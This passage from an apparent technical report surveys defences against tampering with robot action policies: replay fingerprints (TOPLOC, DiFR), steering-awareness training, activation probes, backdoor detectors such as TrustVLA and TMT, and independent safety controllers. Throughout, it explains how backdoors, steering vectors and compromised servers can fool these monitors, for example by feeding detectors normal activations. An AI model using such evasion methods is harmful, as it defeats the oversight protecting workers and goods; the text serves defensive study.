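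Cankaya (2026) argues in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that most of this variation isn't random. Repeated runs on NVIDIA GPUs matched exactly, even on different cards, when the GPU type, weights, software versions, batch size and division of work between GPUs were the same. The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to integers, where the order of addition depended on which part of the GPU finished first.

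Cankaya also wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates the rounding of four types of NVIDIA GPU. In one test of an attention block, it reproduced all 71 million intermediate values exactly. If this worked for a robot policy, the operator could set the tolerance to zero, and even a very small steering change would cause a mismatch. So far the evidence covers only NVIDIA GPUs and language models, and the program was tested on one 4-billion-parameter model.

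Exact matching requires careful records. In Cankaya's tests, changing the version of NVIDIA's software changed the activations by 1 to 5%, so a verification server that misses an update would raise false alarms. A warehouse server that combines requests from several arms also has to log the batch size of every call. Software can instead force the GPU to add numbers in a fixed order, but this can slow the computation. *LLM-42* (2026) reduces this slowdown for language models by computing quickly first, then checking the result in a fixed order and redoing only what differs.

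### TOPLOC

When exact matching isn't possible, the operator needs a fingerprint that tolerates rounding. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) uses the largest activations because rounding affects them least. After every 32 output tokens, the server takes the 128 largest values from the network's last layer and encodes their positions and sizes as the coefficients of a polynomial. This takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full activations. For a robot, one fingerprint per call would add about 45 megabytes a day.

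The trusted machine recomputes the last layer and compares the 128 values. A computer stores each value as an exponent, which gives its rough size, and a mantissa, which gives its digits. TOPLOC rejects the result if more than 38 exponents differ. Where the exponents agree, it compares the mantissas and rejects the result if their average or median difference is too large.

Ong and colleagues based these limits on their own measurements. When they changed only the GPU or the attention software, at most 28 of the 128 exponents differed. When they secretly added an instruction to the prompt, such as one to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. When they swapped one language model for another, at least 125 differed. In their tests, the method detected every changed model, prompt or number format that it was meant to reject, with no false alarms.

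The method is also fast. For a language model with 13 billion parameters, creating the fingerprint took 0.26 milliseconds per token, and checking it took 81 milliseconds. An earlier method, zkLLM, took 803 seconds to produce a cryptographic proof for one run of the same model, according to Karvonen and colleagues.

### DiFR

Karvonen and colleagues developed two checks that detect smaller changes. Activation-DiFR multiplies a vector of activations, *a*, by a random matrix, *P*, which both machines know. The result is a much shorter vector, *f* = *Pa*. The trusted machine computes its own activations, *â*, and fingerprint, *f̂* = *Pâ*, and measures the distance

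*d* = ‖*f* − *f̂*‖.

This works because a random projection approximately preserves distances. If two long vectors are far apart, their short versions usually are too. A language model's activation vector may have 4,096 numbers, while the fingerprints in these tests had between 2 and 32.

The main test was whether the check could detect 4-bit quantisation, in which a provider rounds each weight to one of 16 values to save memory. Activation-DiFR distinguished the rounded model from the original with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect separation) using two output tokens. It needed as many as 16 to 20 tokens to detect a subtler change, storing the key-value cache in 8 bits, in a model whose unaltered runs varied more.

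Token-DiFR needs no access to activations. The server and the trusted machine choose tokens using the same random seed, so they should nearly always choose the same ones, and the check measures how far the server's choices depart from the trusted machine's. It detected 4-bit quantisation with the same AUC within 300 tokens. The method could work directly on a robot policy that outputs action tokens. VLA-0 generates 208 tokens per call, so two calls would produce more than 300.

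The tolerance depends on which differences the operator accepts as normal. Karvonen and colleagues set their tolerance from honest runs on several kinds of hardware, and for one model this wider range hid the smallest errors they had introduced. The warehouse would do better to use the same type of GPU and the same software on both machines.

The check would also need a false-alarm rate below the 1% at which Karvonen and colleagues scored their methods. At 1%, it would raise about 1,700 false alarms a day for an arm that makes 172,800 calls daily. The operator could set a looser limit for each call and combine evidence from many calls to detect smaller changes.

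### Steering and other gaps in the tests

Neither TOPLOC nor DiFR tested a steering vector. In TOPLOC, Ong and colleagues changed the model, the prompt or the number format. In DiFR, Karvonen and colleagues tested compressed weights, a compressed cache, wrong sampling settings and a deliberate sampling bug. Their results suggest that a strong push on the activations would be detectable, since compressing the weights is a much less drastic change than swapping the model. But nobody appears to have measured whether steering just strong enough to change a robot's motion moves the activations further than rounding does in an honest run.

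Ong and colleagues warn that slight changes to a prompt or a fine-tuned model are significantly harder for TOPLOC to detect. Small steering changes might also be harder to detect. A robotics team could test this by steering its own policy in simulation and comparing the resulting fingerprints with those from ordinary runs.

Karvonen and colleagues point out that a matching fingerprint shows that an output can be reproduced, not how the server produced it. A dishonest provider could obtain a text in some other way, run the approved model on it and send the genuine fingerprint from that run. The trusted machine would run the model on the same text, so the fingerprints would match. Similarly, a genuine fingerprint from a robot's model doesn't show that the arm carried out the actions the model computed.

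The operator can narrow this gap by comparing the actions as well. The arm's own computer should record the images it sends and the actions it receives, because a compromised server could falsify its records of both. The arm's computer could also choose the random seed for each call, so that the trusted machine knows which noise the policy should have started from.

*The Blind Spots of Detection* (2026) reports that attacks have defeated checks on distributed inference, where several computers share the work of running one model. Passing a replay check should therefore count as evidence, but not proof, of the pipeline's integrity.

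Cryptographic proofs avoid some of these problems but are far too slow for a robot. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes one for a language model with 70 billion parameters. Producing the record and the proof took about 13.9 hours for one run, and the proof covered only 5 of the 163 parts of the computation. Verifying the proof took 46 seconds and didn't require the model's weights. Not needing the weights would help customers of a closed cloud policy, who can't use TOPLOC or DiFR because they have no copy of the model to run.

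### Replaying a robot's calls

No replay check for a robot policy appears to have been published. To replay a call to a flow-matching policy, the operator would have to record the camera images, joint readings, instruction and random noise for that call, along with any actions the server holds fixed from the previous chunk.

The images take up most of the space. Three images of 224 by 224 pixels, at 3 bytes a pixel, come to about 450 kilobytes a call, or 78 gigabytes a day for an arm that makes two calls a second. The warehouse can store this for a week or two on an ordinary disk. If it compresses the images, it should do so before the policy uses them, since the trusted machine needs exactly the same pixels the policy used.

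Logging the noise takes almost no storage if the operator records only the seed that generated it. *A Watermark for Vision-Language-Action and World Action Models* (2026) shows that the starting noise can leave a detectable trace in the robot's motion. Its method generates the noise with the owner's secret key and later checks the executed actions for the key's pattern. The paper uses this method to identify stolen policies and does not use it to detect tampering.

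Robot actions are continuous numbers, so two untampered runs rarely match exactly, but their differences can be measured in physical units. If an operator's untampered runs differed by no more than the 0.002 centimetres reported in *From Pixels to Actions*, the operator could set the largest allowed difference at 0.01 centimetres. Tampering that made the arm miss a carton by several centimetres would exceed this limit, whether it altered the weights, the activations or the outgoing commands. Deviations within the limit could still add up over many calls.

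Comparing a robot arm's actions may be more useful to a warehouse than comparing activations, because it directly tests what the arm was told to do and engineers can understand the result. A fingerprint of the activations can still help them locate the problem. If the fingerprint matches but the actions don't, someone probably changed the actions after the network computed them.

The trusted machine doesn't have to repeat every call. If an attacker alters a share *p* of the calls and the operator checks *k* calls at random, Cankaya gives the chance of checking at least one altered call as

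1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

If one call in a thousand is altered, rerunning 3,200 calls chosen at random gives a 96% chance of finding at least one altered call. Black and colleagues measured 97 milliseconds of computation per call, so this takes about five minutes. Rerunning all 172,800 calls that one arm makes in a day would take less than five hours, so one trusted GPU could check about five arms every day.

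A random sample is a poor way to catch an attacker who alters only one call. A sample of 3,200 of the 172,800 calls has less than a 2% chance of including the altered one. But if the arm crushes a parcel, engineers can replay the minute before the accident, which is only 120 calls.

### When the result arrives

A replay check can stop a motion only if the result arrives before the arm completes it. Suppose the arm carries out all 50 actions in a chunk at 50 actions a second, so the chunk lasts one second. If the trusted machine reports a mismatch 0.2 seconds after the arm starts, the arm has completed 10 actions and a stop command can cancel the other 40. If the report takes longer than one second, it is still evidence of tampering, but the arm has already completed the motion. If the arm switches to a new chunk after 25 actions, the check has only half a second.

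The operator could make the arm wait until each chunk passes the check. With a second, equally fast GPU, the two machines could compute the chunk at the same time, so the delay might be small. But a trusted machine that fast could also run the policy on its own. With both, an attacker has to alter two machines in the same way, much as the redundant processors at the Saudi plant had to agree. However, this doubles the hardware, and the arm stops whenever either machine fails.

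Overnight replay costs much less because one machine can serve several arms. It would not prevent damage to the first carton, but a mismatch would give staff a reason to disconnect the server before the next shift.

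## Detecting a steered policy from its activations and behaviour

A replay check needs a trusted copy of the policy on a second machine and a full log of the policy's inputs. An operator without these can still look for signs of tampering in the running system. The model itself can be trained to report changes to its activations, or a separate program can monitor the activations or the robot's behaviour. A program that monitors only the robot's motion provides less evidence about the cause of an odd movement, but it is easier to run on a machine that an intruder on the policy server doesn't control.

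### Models trained to report steering

*Steering Awareness* tested whether language models can learn to report that someone has added a vector to their activations. The researchers fine-tuned seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on vectors representing 500 concepts. Some training examples contained no vector, or only random noise, so that the models also learned when to answer no.

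On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 with 32 billion parameters, reported 95.5% of the added vectors, up from 7.9% before training. It named the right concept 71.2% of the time. The weakest model, Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, reported 43.3% of the vectors. No model gave a false alarm in the 125 trials that tested for them, but with so few trials, the true rate could be as high as about 2.4%.

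The models did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of vector. Among vectors computed in other ways, Gemma 2 detected 64 to 96% of those that pointed in much the same direction as the training vectors, but at most 9% of the others. It had learned to recognise one family of directions rather than tampering in general, and an operator can't assume that an attacker's vector belongs to that family.

Training the models to detect steering also did not make them resist it. The researchers steered five of the models toward wrong answers to 150 factual questions, and all five gave the wrong answer more often after the training. The increases ranged from 4.3 to 25.4 percentage points, with the largest in Gemma. Under strong steering, the untrained models often produced nonsense, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The researchers suggest that the part of the computation that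 reports steering doesn't correct the part that produces the answer.

The training had other side effects. Gemma's score on a school mathematics test fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, though slightly weakening the adapter raised it to 33.2% without reducing detection. Qwen, the best detector, complied with 23% of harmful requests when nobody was steering it, compared with 1% before the training. A robotics team that trained its policy this way would have to retest all of the robot's ordinary skills.

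Some language models report added vectors without such training. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) found this in Anthropic's Claude models, which gave no false alarms in 100 trials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that open models also do this, at modest rates and again with no false alarms under the standard prompt, which told the model that someone might have injected a thought. When the researchers only asked whether it noticed anything unusual, the model missed more vectors and gave more false alarms.

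A model's "yes" when asked whether it is being steered may also be weak evidence that it is. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that steering made a small Llama model more likely to answer yes to any question, including whether people can breathe underwater, and that this shift explained all of its apparent detection. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* tested larger models for the same effect and concluded that it could not account for all of their correct reports, so the problem may mainly affect small models.

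### Models that recover from steering

In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied models that recover while the steering continues. They asked five Llama and Gemma models to explain ordinary things, such as how to calculate a probability, and steered them toward an unrelated topic. Llama-3.3-70B sometimes broke off, wrote something like "wait, that's not right" and went back to the question.

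The researchers count a restart as endogenous steering resistance only when the new attempt is better than the first. This occurred in 3.8% of 4,877 steered responses from Llama-3.3-70B and in under 1% of those from each of the other four models. The models never restarted in 7,892 responses without steering. Llama-3.3-70B was the largest of the five, but the experiment can't separate the effect of size from those of design and training.

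A further test suggests that the model reacts mostly to its own text rather than to its altered activations. When McKenzie and colleagues gave an unsteered copy the off-topic opening of a steered answer, the copy restarted in 7 to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2 to 3% for the steered model. About 95% of the copy's restarts improved the answer, compared with about half of the steered model's. The steered model's staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain, because on-topic text alone accounted for only about half of the improvement.

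Neither this study nor *Steering Awareness* tested robots. A VLA that outputs only motions cannot report steering or announce a restart in words. It does get new camera images showing the results of its last actions, and these could prompt a correction much as the off-topic text did. But the nearest evidence is discouraging, because when Grant and colleagues inserted recorded activations into π0.5, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials, although the camera showed the object somewhere else.

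### Reading the activations from outside

The simplest external detector is a probe, which measures how far the activations lie along one direction:

*s* = *d* · *h*,

where *h* is the activation vector and *d* is a direction of length 1. The operator records *s* during ordinary runs and sets an alarm for values outside the usual range. For example, if *s* normally stays between −2 and 2 and steering adds 6, every steered value lies between 4 and 8 and sets off the alarm. Smaller changes overlap with ordinary variation, and the operator has to choose between missing some of them and accepting more false alarms.

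*SteeringFrames* (2026) tested probes on a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model that was steered through specially trained changes to the image, not through direct access to its activations. With the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, a probe on the direction of the steering detected it on 91 to 100% of new prompts. Probes on random directions typically detected it on 6 to 49%, depending on the steering. Random image noise of the same size set off the probes on at most 7% of prompts, so they were responding to the steering and not just to any change in the image.

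Probes are most useful when the operator knows which directions matter. For the warehouse arm, these might include directions for speed and height. Steering can also make a probe misleading. One probe separated harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.99, but steering toward compliance reduced this to 0.55, close to chance. A normal reading on one probe is therefore weak evidence that nobody has altered the activations.

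### Detecting backdoors in robot policies

Other detectors learn what a policy's activations look like in ordinary runs, so they don't need a list of directions. In *TrustVLA*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) estimated how uncertain the policy is about each part of the image at each layer. They found that a backdoor's trigger makes this uncertainty unusually uniform across the image. They set the alarm threshold using only clean runs.

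Tests of the detector on OpenVLA in simulation used two backdoors with visual triggers. BadVLA makes the robot fail, and INFUSE survives a user's own fine-tuning. The detector caught 1,989 of 2,000 runs with BadVLA's trigger and all 2,000 with INFUSE's, with no false alarms in 2,000 clean runs for each. After an alarm, the system searches for a small area of the image that accounts for the abnormal reading and paints over it. This reduced the average share of normal success lost to the trigger from 100% to 7.0% for BadVLA and 2.2% for INFUSE.

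Fu and colleagues also tested the system on a real arm running π0.5 with a BadVLA backdoor, with 30 runs for each of two tasks. When the trigger was present, the arm succeeded once on each task without the defence, and 15 and 24 times with the defence. When the trigger was absent, it succeeded 17 and 28 times. They limit their claims to visual triggers that occupy a small part of the image.

*TMT* (2026) tested a wider range of attacks. Its detector checks whether the tokens entering the backbone look normal and whether the activations change from layer to layer as they do in ordinary runs. The detector was trained on clean runs of three LIBERO tasks and tested on the other seven. The paper also adapted ten earlier methods for comparison, including ReDiffuser and FIPER, which look for unusual or failing behaviour. The table gives the share of triggered runs caught, then the share of clean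 runs falsely flagged.

| Backdoor | What the trigger makes the robot do | *TMT* | Fu and colleagues, retested | ReDiffuser | FIPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadVLA | Fail at its task | 100%; 0.6% | 100%; 0.6% | 100%; 4.0% | 0%; 1.7% |
| GoBA | Pursue a goal the attacker chose | 83.4%; 8.6% | 18.0%; 50.9% | 15.1%; 0.3% | 5.1%; 1.1% |
| DropVLA | Open its gripper at the wrong moment | 73.6%; 0% | 0.4%; 0.4% | 22.8%; 0% | 26.0%; 0% |

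The researchers adapted the rival methods themselves, so another team might get better results with those methods. DropVLA's trigger also includes a word in the instruction, which Fu and colleagues do not claim their detector can handle. Even so, the table is good evidence that a detector's high score against one backdoor is a poor predictor of its score against another.

Much of the difficulty is telling an attack from a new task. When *TMT* fitted the detectors on clean runs of every task, FIPER's detection rate for GoBA rose from 5.1% to 69.6%. *TMT*'s own detector reached 95.4%, and its false alarm rate fell to 0.6%. A warehouse that starts handling a new kind of carton should therefore collect clean runs with it and refit the detector before relying on its alarms.

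On a real arm running π0.5, *TMT*'s detector caught every GoBA run on two new tasks without a false alarm. One older, simpler method did equally well, and the test had only 30 runs per task. *TMT* chose which change between layers to monitor after the detector had flagged an attack on a familiar task. The figures for new tasks therefore describe a detector configured using an earlier detection of the same backdoor, which an operator facing a first attack would not have.

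Neither study tested a steering vector. The check on changes between layers comes closest to such a test, because an added vector is a change that the layer's own computation didn't produce. A team could try the check on steering vectors in simulation before relying on it.

### Altered features in split inference

In *Noise-Aware Misclassification Attack Detection in Collaborative DNN Inference*, Yousefi and Debroy (2026) tested the detection of altered activations in a system where a small device runs a network's first layers and sends the resulting activations to a server. An attacker on the link replaces these activations with values that lead the server to a wrong answer. The tests used three image classifiers and pictures from CIFAR-100, a standard collection of small photographs in 100 categories.

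One kind of detector uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress ordinary activations and rebuild them. It rebuilds altered activations less accurately, so a large error suggests tampering. On a link without interference, one existing detector of this kind caught 94.5% of altered activations, with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%. Interference raised that rate to 30.1%, because the autoencoder also rebuilds activations poorly when interference has damaged them.

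Yousefi and Debroy added measurements that help separate scattered interference from deliberate changes. Depending on the attack, one classifier's AUC was 0.82 to 0.86 under moderate interference, 0.56 to 0.85 under severe interference and 0.47 to 0.69 under extreme interference. They assumed that the attacker has no access to the detector and gets no feedback from it, so these results don't show how well the detector would do against an attacker who knows how it works.

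An encrypted and authenticated link is a simpler defence against this attacker. A detector would be more useful against the operator of a server that sends activations to an action expert on the robot, because the detector would run on the robot, where that operator can't change it. Checking one set of activations took 6.5 to 47 milliseconds in these tests, which might be acceptable for an arm that needs a new chunk every half second. Nobody appears to have tested such a detector on a robot policy.

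### Detecting failure and odd motion

Failure detectors predict that a robot is about to fail, whatever the cause. *SAFE* (2025) trained a small network on the last-layer activations of three VLAs, using both successful and failed runs. The network gives each moment a failure score, and the detector raises an alarm when

*s*ₜ > *μ*ₜ + *h*ₜ,

where *s*ₜ is the score at time *t*, *μ*ₜ is the average score of successful runs at that time and *h*ₜ is a margin. The operator chooses an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%, and a statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin so that no more than about 5% of successful runs ever cross the line.

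The guarantee on false alarms holds only if new runs resemble those used to set the margin. On new tasks, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five sets of tests. *SAFE* reports an average AUC of 0.78 for new tasks in simulation. On a real Franka arm, with 30 successful and 30 failed runs for each of 13 tasks, no method exceeded an AUC of 0.64 on new tasks. The detector adds less than a millisecond per call, so a warehouse could run it all the time, but at that accuracy its alarms would be a poor reason to stop the arm. *SAFE* tested the detector on ordinary failures, not on attacks.

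A failure detector can miss a robot that competently does the wrong task. The detector learns signs of trouble, such as a missed grasp, a frozen arm or an object slipping from the gripper, and a policy that smoothly places a box in the wrong carton shows none of these. The table's results for ReDiffuser only partly fit this explanation. ReDiffuser caught every BadVLA run but only 15.1% of the GoBA runs, in which the robot pursues another goal. However, it also missed most of the DropVLA runs, in which the backdoor does disrupt the task. Replayed activations could also make a robot do the wrong task competently. When the arm in Grant and colleagues' work followed a recording of a different task, a failure detector might have classed the motion as a success.

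In *ActFovea*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead check whether the camera images, joint readings and planned actions are consistent with one another. For example, if the joint readings show that the arm has moved but the image hasn't changed, the image is probably old. They tested this with π0 on 40 simulated LIBERO tasks. When they added a gradual drift to the policy's actions, the check and its corrections raised the success rate from 83.1% to 90.1%, compared with 92.7% for the undisturbed policy. When they kept feeding the policy the same old image, the system halted the arm safely in every trial.

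This check can detect only disturbances that occur before it inspects the action chunk. It may also miss a smooth movement toward the wrong carton, because it tests whether the motion fits the scene, and that motion can. Catching that error requires comparing the result with the order, for example by using a barcode reader to check which carton the box went into. This doesn't require access to the policy, but it finds the error only after the arm has made it.

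### How many alarms a team can handle

Suppose a detector checks the warehouse arm five times a second and wrongly raises an alarm on 0.1% of ordinary checks. It makes 18,000 checks an hour, so it raises 432 false alarms a day. If someone tampers with ten checks during the day and the detector catches nine of them, only about 2% of the day's alarms are real. Staff who investigate dozens of false alarms before finding a real one are likely to stop looking carefully.

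The operator can reduce the number of false alarms by requiring two alarms in a row. If errors were independent, both checks would raise a false alarm only once in a million pairs, or about once every 56 hours. In practice, two images taken a fifth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a false alarm on the first will often be repeated on the second. The team therefore has to measure the improvement on its own recordings. The rule also delays every real alarm and misses tampering that affects only one check.

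Published false-alarm rates are often per run rather than per check. If each of the arm's 10,000 daily picks counts as one run, a rate of 8.6% means 860 false alarms a day, and 0.6% means about 60. Fu and colleagues had no false alarms in 2,000 runs, but that result is still compatible with a true rate of 0.15%, or 15 a day.

An alarm could trigger a milder response than stopping the arm, such as marking the call for a later replay check or saving the last minute of camera images. A false alarm would then do almost no harm. The operator could reserve a stop for repeated alarms or for alarms that a second, unrelated detector confirms.

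### When the detector runs on the compromised server

A detector that reads activations usually runs on the machine that computes them. An intruder who controls the policy server can switch the detector off, change its threshold or give it ordinary activations while the robot uses others, much as the malware at Natanz played back normal readings. The lack of an alarm from that server is therefore no evidence that the intruder is absent. Moving the detector to another machine doesn't solve this if the server still supplies the activations, because the server can send false ones.

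Such a detector is still useful against adversaries who don't control the server. The studies of backdoors assume that the attacker published a bad model some time ago, and that the user now runs it on a trusted machine and can inspect its activations. The detector is also useful when someone supplies a poisoned steering file that contains only numbers, or when an engineer raises a steering setting with good intentions and has no wish to hide the effect. A malicious runtime extension is harder to detect, because it may run with the same permissions as the detector and be able to alter it.

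Alarms can also help against an intruder if, like the server's other logs, they go immediately to a system that the intruder can't edit. The detector should send a regular signal while it is working, so that staff treat silence as a fault to investigate. An intruder who fully controls the server can fake this signal, so silence reveals only a detector that has crashed or that someone has switched off carelessly.

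A detector that monitors the arm's motion can work without the server if it uses independent records, such as joint readings from the arm's own computer and images from a separate camera. To prevent damage, it also needs a way to stop the arm without going through the server.

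## Safety limits enforced outside the policy

The warehouse's safety controller can stop the arm even if no one knows whether an intruder altered the policy. It can enforce limits on the arm's speed, force, position and distance from people.

### How a safety controller works

The controller reads sensors on the joints, calculates the arm's position and speed, and compares them with limits that an engineer set during installation. If the arm crosses a limit, the controller brakes it and cuts power to the motors.

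The main international standard for this equipment is ISO 10218. iTeh Standards' *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* lists the kinds of limit it covers, including mechanical stops and software limits, and two methods for robots that work near people. One method restricts the force the arm can exert if it touches someone. The other, speed and separation monitoring, keeps enough distance for the arm to stop before a person reaches it. In simplified form, that distance is

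*S* = *v*ₚ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ₐ*t*ᵣ + *d* + *m*,

where *v*ₚ is the person's walking speed, *v*ₐ the arm's speed, *t*ᵣ the controller's reaction time, *t*ₛ the braking time, *d* the distance the arm covers while braking and *m* a margin for measurement errors. Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres a second, the arm moves at 2, the controller reacts in 0.1 seconds, and braking takes 0.3 seconds and 0.3 metres. With a margin of 0.2 metres, the arm has to start stopping when the person is 1.34 metres away. At 0.25 metres a second, with the same brakes, 0.45 metres is enough.

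The standard also specifies how reliable each function must be. According to the consultancy IBF Solutions, the emergency stop needs performance level c by default. The protective stop, which sensors can trigger, needs the stricter level d. So does the reduced-speed function, which limits the arm to 250 millimetres a second. Level d allows, on average, fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. These ratings don't measure security, since an attacker who raises the speed limit in the program leaves the hardware as reliable as before.

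### Runtime assurance

Stopping interrupts the work, and some machines can't stop safely. A runtime-assurance design instead switches to a simple, verified controller when the learned one is about to cross a limit. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) lists its parts as a high-performance learned controller, a monitor, a verified safe controller and a mechanism that switches between the controllers. The paper recommends this approach partly because fully verifying a realistic learned system is still infeasible.

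The switch has to happen while the safe controller can still prevent harm. If the safe controller only brakes, the arm's distance *D* from a boundary must satisfy

*D* > *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*),

where *t* is the time until the next check, *v* the highest speed the arm could reach by then and *a* the deceleration its brakes can achieve. With a speed of 1 metre a second, a check every 0.02 seconds and a deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, the safe controller has to take over 12 centimetres before the boundary.

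Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, worked out when such a guarantee survives an attack on the learned controller. In their model, a gate keeps a set of actions that it has certified as safe. It carries out a proposed action only if the action is in that set, and otherwise switches to a certified fallback. If the gate follows fixed rules without any randomness, the probability of breaking a safety limit during a run is at most

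Γ + *η*,

where Γ is the chance that the gate's estimate of the robot's situation is ever wrong, and *η* the chance that the safety argument made at design time fails. Neither term depends on the policy. The bound therefore stays the same even if an adversary replaces the policy in the middle of a run. If Γ is 0.1% and *η* is 0.05%, the limit is 0.15% for an honest policy and for a hostile one.

This is a mathematical proof rather than a robot experiment, so it applies to the warehouse only if the warehouse meets its conditions. The policy must have no route to the motors except through the gate, and the gate must not relax its checks because of anything the policy reports. The gate must also certify the whole set of permitted actions rather than test proposals one at a time. If a test wrongly passes 5% of unsafe actions and its errors are independent, a planner that keeps proposing new unsafe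 actions has a 40% chance of getting one through in 10 tries and a 92% chance in 50. Ordinary planners often retry after a refusal, so this can happen without an attacker. Learned monitors have similar error rates, which is a reason not to use one as the only gate.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, applied Simplex to mobile robots that follow a path. In their experiments, the design kept the robot safe from injected faults and from the errors of a controller trained by imitation, as most VLAs are. Faults are a weaker test than an adversary who chooses the worst possible action.

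### What has to be independent

A safety controller constrains a compromised policy server only if the server can't influence the controller's measurements, limits or ability to stop the arm.

| What must be separate | What an intruder could do otherwise | Arrangement in the warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Hide a person or report a false speed | Joint sensors and a floor-level scanner wired to the safety controller, not camera images that pass through the server |
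| Power to stop | Ignore or delay a stop command | A circuit that removes motor power without the cooperation of the server or the arm's own computer |
| Network | Reach the safety controller from the server and reprogram it | No route from the server to the port that engineers use for programming |
| Administrator accounts | Change the limits with a stolen server password | Different people and credentials, and a physical key for changes |

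The last two rows matter because attackers have already tried to reprogram safety controllers, with the Triton malware.

The safety controller may still need some information from the server. For example, a heavier load can take longer to stop, so the controller needs to know the weight in the gripper. If the server supplies that number, an intruder can make the calculated stopping distance too short. The controller should measure the load itself or always assume the heaviest load the arm may carry. Wan and colleagues' analysis suggests a general rule that the server may request a tighter limit, such as a lower speed, but never a looser one.

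### Three outcomes for the warehouse arm

Suppose an engineer is working inside the arm's enclosure with the reduced-speed function on, and altered activations make the policy command a violent swing. At 50 actions a second and a limit of 250 millimetres a second, consecutive target positions can be at most 5 millimetres apart. The altered action chunk puts them 5 centimetres apart, which would require 2.5 metres a second. The safety controller detects the excess speed from the joint sensors and stops the arm. The arm still moves a little while the controller reacts and brakes, so the limit has to allow for that movement.

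In a second case, the arm places a heavy box on a carton of glassware, at normal speed and in a place it visits hundreds of times a day. The glasses break, but limits on speed, force and position can't distinguish this from a correct placement. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes a similar gap in self-driving cars, where most runtime assurance prevents collisions but doesn't check whether the car can still complete its journey. The paper adds a check that compares each high-level command with the goals of the trip. A barcode check on each placement could similarly protect the glassware if it also used a list of fragile goods, kept on a computer that the policy server can't alter. Someone would have to keep that list up to date.

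In the third case, a permitted motion is dangerous only because of what the gripper holds. The arm moves past a worker at an approved speed and distance, but it is holding an unsheathed knife from a damaged package instead of a box. In its standard for complete robot installations, ISO (2025) similarly contrasts a small but harmful hot metal bolt with a large, harmless box of paper tissues. The standard doesn't cover loads that are dangerous by nature, such as acids or molten metal, so an operator who handles them needs a separate assessment.

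Better rules can't solve this if the sensors can't tell the loads apart. Wan and colleagues proved that

*α* + *β* + *δ* ≥ 1,

where *α* is the chance of permitting the motion when it is unsafe, *β* the chance of refusing the same motion when it is safe, and *δ* a measure from 0 to 1 of how well the sensors distinguish the two situations. If they can't distinguish them at all, *δ* is 0. A gate that refuses only 5% of harmless loads must then permit at least 95% of dangerous ones. The warehouse can add a sensor that identifies the load, keep sharp goods out of the arm's bins, or use a speed and distance that would be safe for any load it might pick up. Keeping the goods out is probably cheapest, although it fails if someone puts a knife in the wrong bin.

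### What the current rules require

ISO published a revision of ISO 10218 in 2025. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* reports that Part 1, which covers the robot itself, requires more than 20 safety functions, compared with just a few in the 2011 edition. The revision also requires a cybersecurity risk assessment. According to ELE Times, the revision refers to a 2023 technical specification that defers to IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems.

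IEC 62443 covers how suppliers develop products securely and which protections systems and components need. Its main technical parts first appeared between 2013 and 2019, before the first VLAs, and they give a policy only the protections they give any other software.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is legally binding and applies from 20 January 2027. Machines already on the market under the previous directive can remain there. The regulation's section on "protection against corruption" requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional changes. The machine must also collect evidence of changes to its software or configuration. Its control system must withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties" where the risks call for it.

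| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Requirement concerning tampering | Specific treatment of learned systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025, voluntary | Cybersecurity risk assessment | Apparently none |
| IEC 62443 | In use, voluntary | Secure development, and protections for systems and components | None in the main technical parts |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Protection of safety-critical software and data, and evidence of changes | Some, for "self-evolving" systems and learned safety components |
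| AI requirements to be added to the Machinery Regulation | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 | To reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems | Yes, but the Commission still has to adopt the details |

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to addressing learned policies. An outside body must assess safety components that use machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". A learned detector that stops the arm to protect people could fall under this rule, but a policy that only moves boxes would not. Another rule prohibits self-evolving control systems from making a machine act beyond its "defined task and movement space". A safety controller can enforce the movement space, but the glassware example shows why the defined task is harder to enforce. It is unclear whether a policy counts as self-evolving if its weights stay fixed after training.

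The protection against corruption has a similar gap. If the arm's safety depends entirely on a separate controller, the manufacturer could argue that only the controller's software is critical and protect only that. People would be safer, but an intruder could still make the arm damage goods. Changing a stored steering setting might count as a configuration change and leave the required evidence, while altering activations during a single call might leave none.

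A European standard, EN 50742, will explain how to meet the corruption requirement. IBF Solutions' *Planned standard for protection against corruption* reports that the final draft was in its last vote in October 2026. The standard ranks the protection each safety function needs from SRSL0, for completely isolated networks, to SRSL3, for functions that attackers are very likely to target. Manufacturers can follow the standard's own method or IEC 62443. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2026) notes that the standard doesn't cover the safety of control systems themselves, so it can't replace ISO 10218.

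The later AI requirements come from the Digital Omnibus, which took effect in July 2026. It removed machinery from most of the AI Act's direct requirements and told the European Commission to write equivalent ones into the Machinery Regulation. Under the final text (Council of the EU, 2026), an AI system used only for automation or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Whether the warehouse policy counts as a safety component may therefore depend on how well the separate safety controller contains the policy's failures. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) reported in August that no harmonised machinery standards on AI were available yet.

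### The cost in speed and usefulness

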